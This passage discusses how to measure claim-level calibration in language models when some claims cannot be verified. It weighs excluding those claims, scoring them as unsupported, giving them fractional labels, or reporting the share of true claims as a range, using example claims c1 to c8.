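If the test leaves out undecidable claims, such as the one about the workbench (c7), its result applies only to claims that the checker could settle, which may be the ones about better-known subjects. If the test counts undecidable claims as unsupported, the confidence has to match the chance that a search will confirm the claim, which is lower than the chance that the claim is true.

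CURE's first stage teaches the model to give inconclusive claims a confidence of around 0.5. If the final test counts those claims as unsupported, as VeriScore normally does, even a model that learned this perfectly would have a gap of about 0.5 between its confidence and the label on each one.

An evaluator could instead give undecidable claims a fractional label. *Atomic Calibration* describes a version of calibration error that accepts labels between 0 and 1, and uses it for whole responses. With the same formula, an evaluator could label each undecidable claim 0.57, the share of such claims that FactBench's annotators found to be factual. This would be reasonable for a large group of claims from a similar source, but the evaluator couldn't use it to check whether the model is right to be more confident in one of them than in another.

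The safest approach is to report the share of true claims as a range. For c1 to c7, that share is 3/7 = 0.43 if the workbench claim is false and 4/7 = 0.57 if it is true. The average confidence is 0.65, so the model is overconfident on average in either case. The range is much wider when many claims are unsettled, as in Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia articles.

The remark about the museum's charm (c8) has no outcome to compare with its confidence, so the calibration error should exclude it. An evaluator could instead ask the model what share of visitors would agree with the remark, and a survey could test an answer such as 70%. But that answer would be a different claim from the one in the response.
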